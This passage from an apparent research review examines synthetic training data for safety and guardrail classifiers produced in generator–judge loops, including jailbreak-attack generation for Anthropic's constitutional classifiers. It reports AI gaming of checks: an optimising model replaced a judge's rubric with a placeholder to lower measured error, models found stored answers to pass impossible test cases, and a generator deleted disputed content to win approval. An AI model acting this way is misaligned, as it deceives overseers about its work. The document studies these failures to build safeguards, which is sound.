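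Accuracy alone can mislead on such a test. Lakara and colleagues tested Fence's off-topic guardrail on 200 real queries with human labels, 154 of them on topic. The guardrail was right on 76 percent, while a classifier that labels every query "safe" (on topic) would be right on 77 percent. The guardrail did better on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, scoring 0.66 against about 0.44 for always answering "safe". It caught some off-topic queries, but its accuracy was no higher because it wrongly flagged about as many on-topic ones.

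### Limiting what the generator learns about the judge

The easiest safeguard is to use a fresh judge with no record of earlier rounds, as BARRED already does. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, the scores from such a judge stayed close to the human scores. A fresh judge prevents errors that come from a shared history, but not errors the model makes in every conversation, such as always treating symptom lists as health advice.

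A second judge from a different model family can help more if the generator never receives its objections. The developer would only record how often this judge agrees with the accepted labels in each round. Wahi similarly hides some test cases from the models that revise a prompt, and the program that runs the loop records only the overall pass rate on them. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. This suggests a real improvement, although the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two cases.

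If a hidden judge's agreement fell from one round to the next, that would be a warning. Steady agreement would be weaker evidence that the data are sound, because judges from different companies share many errors.

Capping the number of rounds, which Wahi calls "a mitigation, not a solution", limits how many objections can influence an example. In the running example, stopping after one round leaves 6.8 percent of the labels wrong, compared with 9.8 percent without a cap. But it also leaves 838 examples instead of 1,000, and the missing 162 are probably harder than average.

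The audit can help set the cap. If the repairs accepted in round 2 are wrong more often than accepted fresh drafts for the same prompts, the generator should start over after round 1 instead of revising again.

### Keeping failed and contested cases

Examples that still fail at the cap shouldn't vanish without a record. CausalSynth logs them, and a policy loop could do the same for each dimension and label. If the developer requested 100 compliant symptom lists and the judge accepted 40, each of the 40 could count two and a half times in training:

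weight = examples requested ÷ examples accepted

Giving certain examples more weight takes almost no extra work, but it can't supply a kind of text that the judge never accepts, and it also gives more weight to any wrong labels among those examples. It is safe only after people have checked a sample of them.

The log also helps find judge quirks. HaloGuard's pipeline translated harmful prompts into other languages and used a model to verify that each translation kept the harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, the verifier rejected 29 of 30 translations that were accurate according to a manual review and an automatic check. The developers therefore turned the verifier off for Amharic and some other African languages. In a refine-until-accepted loop, the generator would have rewritten those 29 accurate translations until they passed a verifier that couldn't assess them.

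*HaloGuard 1.0* also recommends treating repeated failures in one part of a policy as a sign that the policy or the generator's prompt needs fixing. Its pipeline keeps both rejected and rewritten records for this purpose. But the judge itself rewrites faulty prompts, and the report doesn't describe a separate check of the rewrites.

Contested cases can go to people instead of back to the generator. This prevents the generator from deleting the disputed part to get agreement, as it did with the conjunctivitis symptoms. In BARRED's plan-checking task, people would have to review more than 400 cases, which would take one person about 14 hours at two minutes per case. That is feasible for a single policy, but a company with hundreds of policies would have to select the most important cases.

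There is little direct evidence that human review of contested cases produces better classifiers. HaloGuard's developers recommend that people review live prompts when their models remain uncertain, but they didn't test this. Reviewing only contested cases would also miss errors that the judges agree on, so people should label some unanimous cases too. If the reviewers can't agree, the people who wrote the policy should decide and add their decision to the policy, so that it applies to later examples.

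Adding human-labelled data in every round of the loop may not be enough to offset a biased filter, according to the theoretical work on repeated rounds.

### Checking that the example is still hard

A developer can also check that each example still poses the intended difficulty, as the verifier in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* does. The paper's system, Forge, collects tasks that a language-model program fails and generates new examples that target the same weakness.

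In one case, the program had to name the actor who played Marty McFly. It answered "Michael J. Fox", but the expected answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge then wrote several related questions, each with a different purpose. One kept the same clues but asked for the name the actor uses professionally, which made "Michael J. Fox" correct. The verifier had to confirm that the answer was right and that the question tested this distinction.

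The paper reports 270 attempted examples on four benchmarks. Forge accepted 234, and 11 failed for technical reasons such as unreadable output. Of the 25 that the verifier rejected, 9 were invalid, 7 were valid but didn't serve their purpose, and 9 failed on both counts. Checking only validity would have let the 7 through, about 3 percent of all valid examples.

The share could be higher in BARRED, where the generator rewrites rejected examples until they pass, than in Forge, which discards them. The second check in BARRED would therefore have to run after every revision.

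Forge's results suggest that targeting matters, although the paper doesn't test the system without its verifier. Adding examples based on randomly chosen training items lowered the average score from 64.2 to 62.4. Targeting known weaknesses raised it to 68.2, and giving each example a specific purpose raised it to 72.2.

The check requires at least one more model call per example and can also be wrong. A signal that takes less compute is the untrained classifier's accuracy on each round's accepted examples. If accuracy rises across rounds, the examples may be getting easier, but cleaner labels could also explain the rise.

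### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Developers who find a quirk will naturally try to correct it in the judge's prompt. Wahi did this with a judge that rated code quality in 54 repositories on a scale of 1 to 5, and compared its scores with reference scores after each change.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
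| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of edits to the rubric did not improve agreement. The sixth round changed only the order of the output, so that the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. A model that gives its score first may invent reasons to fit it.

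One of the judge's mistakes suggests why rubric edits may not be enough. A piece of code caught every error and silently discarded it, which makes faults hard to find. The judge described this as defensive programming and gave the code 4 out of 5. Telling the judge to read more carefully wouldn't help, since it had already found the relevant lines but misjudged their effect.

The improvement is small in absolute terms, from 23 matching repositories to 28, and the original prompt already matched 25. Each figure comes from a single run. People scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models.

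The results also show that a small tuning set can be misleading. The judge reached 80 percent agreement on the 15 repositories used to tune it, but only 51.9 percent on all 54 with the same prompt. A developer who corrects a policy judge should therefore test it on human-labelled texts that weren't used for the corrections.

Asking for reasons first takes little effort, and there is no obvious argument against it. But the experiment involved numerical scores for code, and the benefit might be smaller for a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a policy.

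### Rules that overrule the judge

Wahi's main recommendation is to have ordinary program code make the final decision wherever possible. In an early prototype, the optimising model replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The test program could no longer read the judge's answers, so it silently filled in a score of 3 each time. Because 3 was closer to the average human score than the judge's real scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt.

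The later system runs four mechanical checks on every proposed change. They limit the number of edits and the number of added examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt and its output format still work. A language model reviews the proposals that pass, but it can't reverse a mechanical rejection. The system then reruns the tests and undoes any change that lowers the pass rate.

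In about 50 iterations, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Retesting caught six of them, more than any single rule did. Those six had passed the mechanical checks and the model's review but made the results worse, in one case lowering the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

The equivalent for a policy classifier is to train it with each new batch and drop the batch if the classifier's score on human-labelled examples falls. This requires a training run per batch. It also requires a second human-labelled set for the final evaluation, because repeatedly choosing batches by the score on one set gradually fits the data to that set.

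Few policies allow mechanical checks of the label itself. Of BARRED's four tasks, plan checking comes closest, because a program can compare the tools in a plan with the permitted list. For the rule on repeated messages, a program can count identical messages but not rephrased ones. For the GPS rule, it can find coordinates but can't easily tell whether they belong to an employee or a service centre. For health advice, it is hard to think of any useful check.

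A partial check can still help. A chat labelled as a violation of the GPS rule should contain a location, so a program could flag any without coordinates. This would remove some false acceptances and leave the other chats to the judge.

Mechanical rules can have quirks too. One of Wahi's tests accepted a model's quote from a contract only if it overlapped by at least half with the passage a human reviewer had marked. The rule failed correct answers that left out standard wording. A generator that had to satisfy such a rule would learn to include the standard wording every time.

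Planted examples are another way to monitor a judge. One contract test accidentally included a case that no sensible answer could pass, because the reference answer counted an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some models still passed all 47 cases, which showed that they had found the stored answers. When models had no access to files, the pass rate was 68.1 percent. Wahi now adds impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

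In a training-data loop, the developer could add examples that people know are mislabeled and count how many the judge accepts. The errors should be subtle, since a judge that catches obvious ones may still accept convincing ones.

### Examples from both sides of the boundary

Even with perfect labels, the classifier's boundary stays uncertain if the accepted set has no examples near it. One remedy is to list the cases the classifier should allow as carefully as those it should block.

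*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic used a written policy to generate training data for classifiers that guard its Claude models against questions about chemical weapons. The policy, called a constitution, lists harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A language model writes examples of both. Another model removes accidental refusals, but no judge sends examples back for revision.

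To measure the value of the harmless list, the researchers trained a version without the examples generated from it. Both versions trained on the same fixed pool of ordinary harmless texts. Including the list's examples improved robustness, the ability to block attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms, by more than 40 percent, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless questions better can use a stricter cut-off without blocking too many of them.

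This policy allows harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry. In a further test, the researchers removed these groups one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, but the group that mattered most differed between the classifier that reads users' messages and the one that reads Claude's answers. So cases far from the boundary are worth adding too.

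The same project offers some of the clearest evidence that a judge's false acceptances can harm a classifier. The researchers had a model write new attacks and used other models to judge which had succeeded. When they trained the classifier on all the attacks that passed, it blocked too many harmless requests. Many of the attacks that passed had not obtained an answer to the harmful question.

Sharma and colleagues fixed this with a stricter check. A model compared each answer with one that an unrestricted model had given to the original question, and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. They also added nearly as many harmless questions about dangerous topics. Together, the generated attacks and these questions usually made up less than 2 percent of the training data. The check relied on a definite reference answer, which most policy judges don't have.

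Classifiers also did better when trained from a base model than from a version that had already learned to avoid harm. The researchers suspect that the earlier safety training had taught the model an idea of harm that conflicted with the narrower policy. If a policy differs from ordinary safety rules, a developer could train classifiers from both kinds of starting model and compare them on human-labelled cases.

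False alarms remained concentrated in difficult subjects. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but they wrongly flagged 26 percent of the questions in an advanced chemistry test. Early experiments reduced such errors by adding harmless categories that a previous classifier had blocked too often. This is also a feedback loop, but it starts from observed mistakes instead of a judge's approval.

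Anthropic has since reduced false alarms further. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on production traffic, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also describes a much lower refusal rate than before. The new system evaluates each answer together with the conversation around it, uses classifiers that need little compute to decide which exchanges need a more compute-intensive one, and draws on the language model's internal activity. Because so much changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to better harmless data.

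The false-positive rate can also be low on average but high in one field. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85 percent because of false positives. The company continued to block requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Developers should therefore report false positives separately for each part of a policy.

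HaloGuard has an even larger share of harmless examples. Of its 1.26 million records, 47.9 percent are harmless cases near a boundary, 35.0 percent are harmful, and the rest are ordinary harmless prompts. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists words that also occur in legitimate questions. For arson, one such word is "accelerant", which also comes up in fire investigation. No experiment isolated the effect of the boundary cases.

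When only one class of training data gets a new feature, a classifier can learn to use that feature to identify the class. For an early version of the classifier, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing itself as a danger sign, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

Translating both sides reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The smaller model still wrongly flagged 68.5 percent of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7 percent in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1 percent in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to thin coverage of the boundary in those languages. A shortage of harmless examples can't be the whole explanation, because they made up about 70 percent of the training data in both language groups, a larger share than in English.

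Running examples of both labels through the same loop also removes some obvious clues to the label, such as the longer sentences that GRAID's revisions produced. But it won't correct a judge that puts the boundary in the wrong place. If the judge misclassifies symptom lists, the classifier will learn the same error more precisely from more examples on both sides.

### When the second model judges realism

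Fence uses no judge of policy violations. Its critic gives feedback only on whether a message looks real, so the classifier can't learn the critic's interpretation of the policy.

The feedback did help on real, human-labelled test data. Compared with data from a single pass of the generator, data produced with feedback raised the classifier's macro F1 from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injection, in which a user tries to override a chatbot's instructions. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic queries. GPT-5.2, given only a prompt, scored 0.73 on prompt injection and 0.45 on off-topic queries.

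A classifier could also get every training label right by recognising machine-written text, because all the safe training examples were real and all the unsafe ones were synthetic. More realistic violations make this harder, which may explain part of the improvement. But any sign of machine writing that the critic overlooks still identifies an example as unsafe. The critic's prompt is fixed, so the critic can't learn to look for new signs as the generator changes.

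The critic could also cause wrong labels. Every real message in the data is harmless, so a synthetic message can look more real by being harmless too. A generator asked for an off-topic question might produce one so close to the bank's business that it is actually on topic, and the critic would count this as a success. No later step checks the label. Such mislabeled questions could explain the false alarms on the off-topic test, but so could the small training set of 500 queries.

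A developer could generate harmless messages as well as violations, and add whatever real violations are available. The critic would then compare real and synthetic messages with the same label, so a message couldn't pass as real just by being harmless. People would still need to check a sample of the labels, because a realistic message can have the wrong label under the policy.
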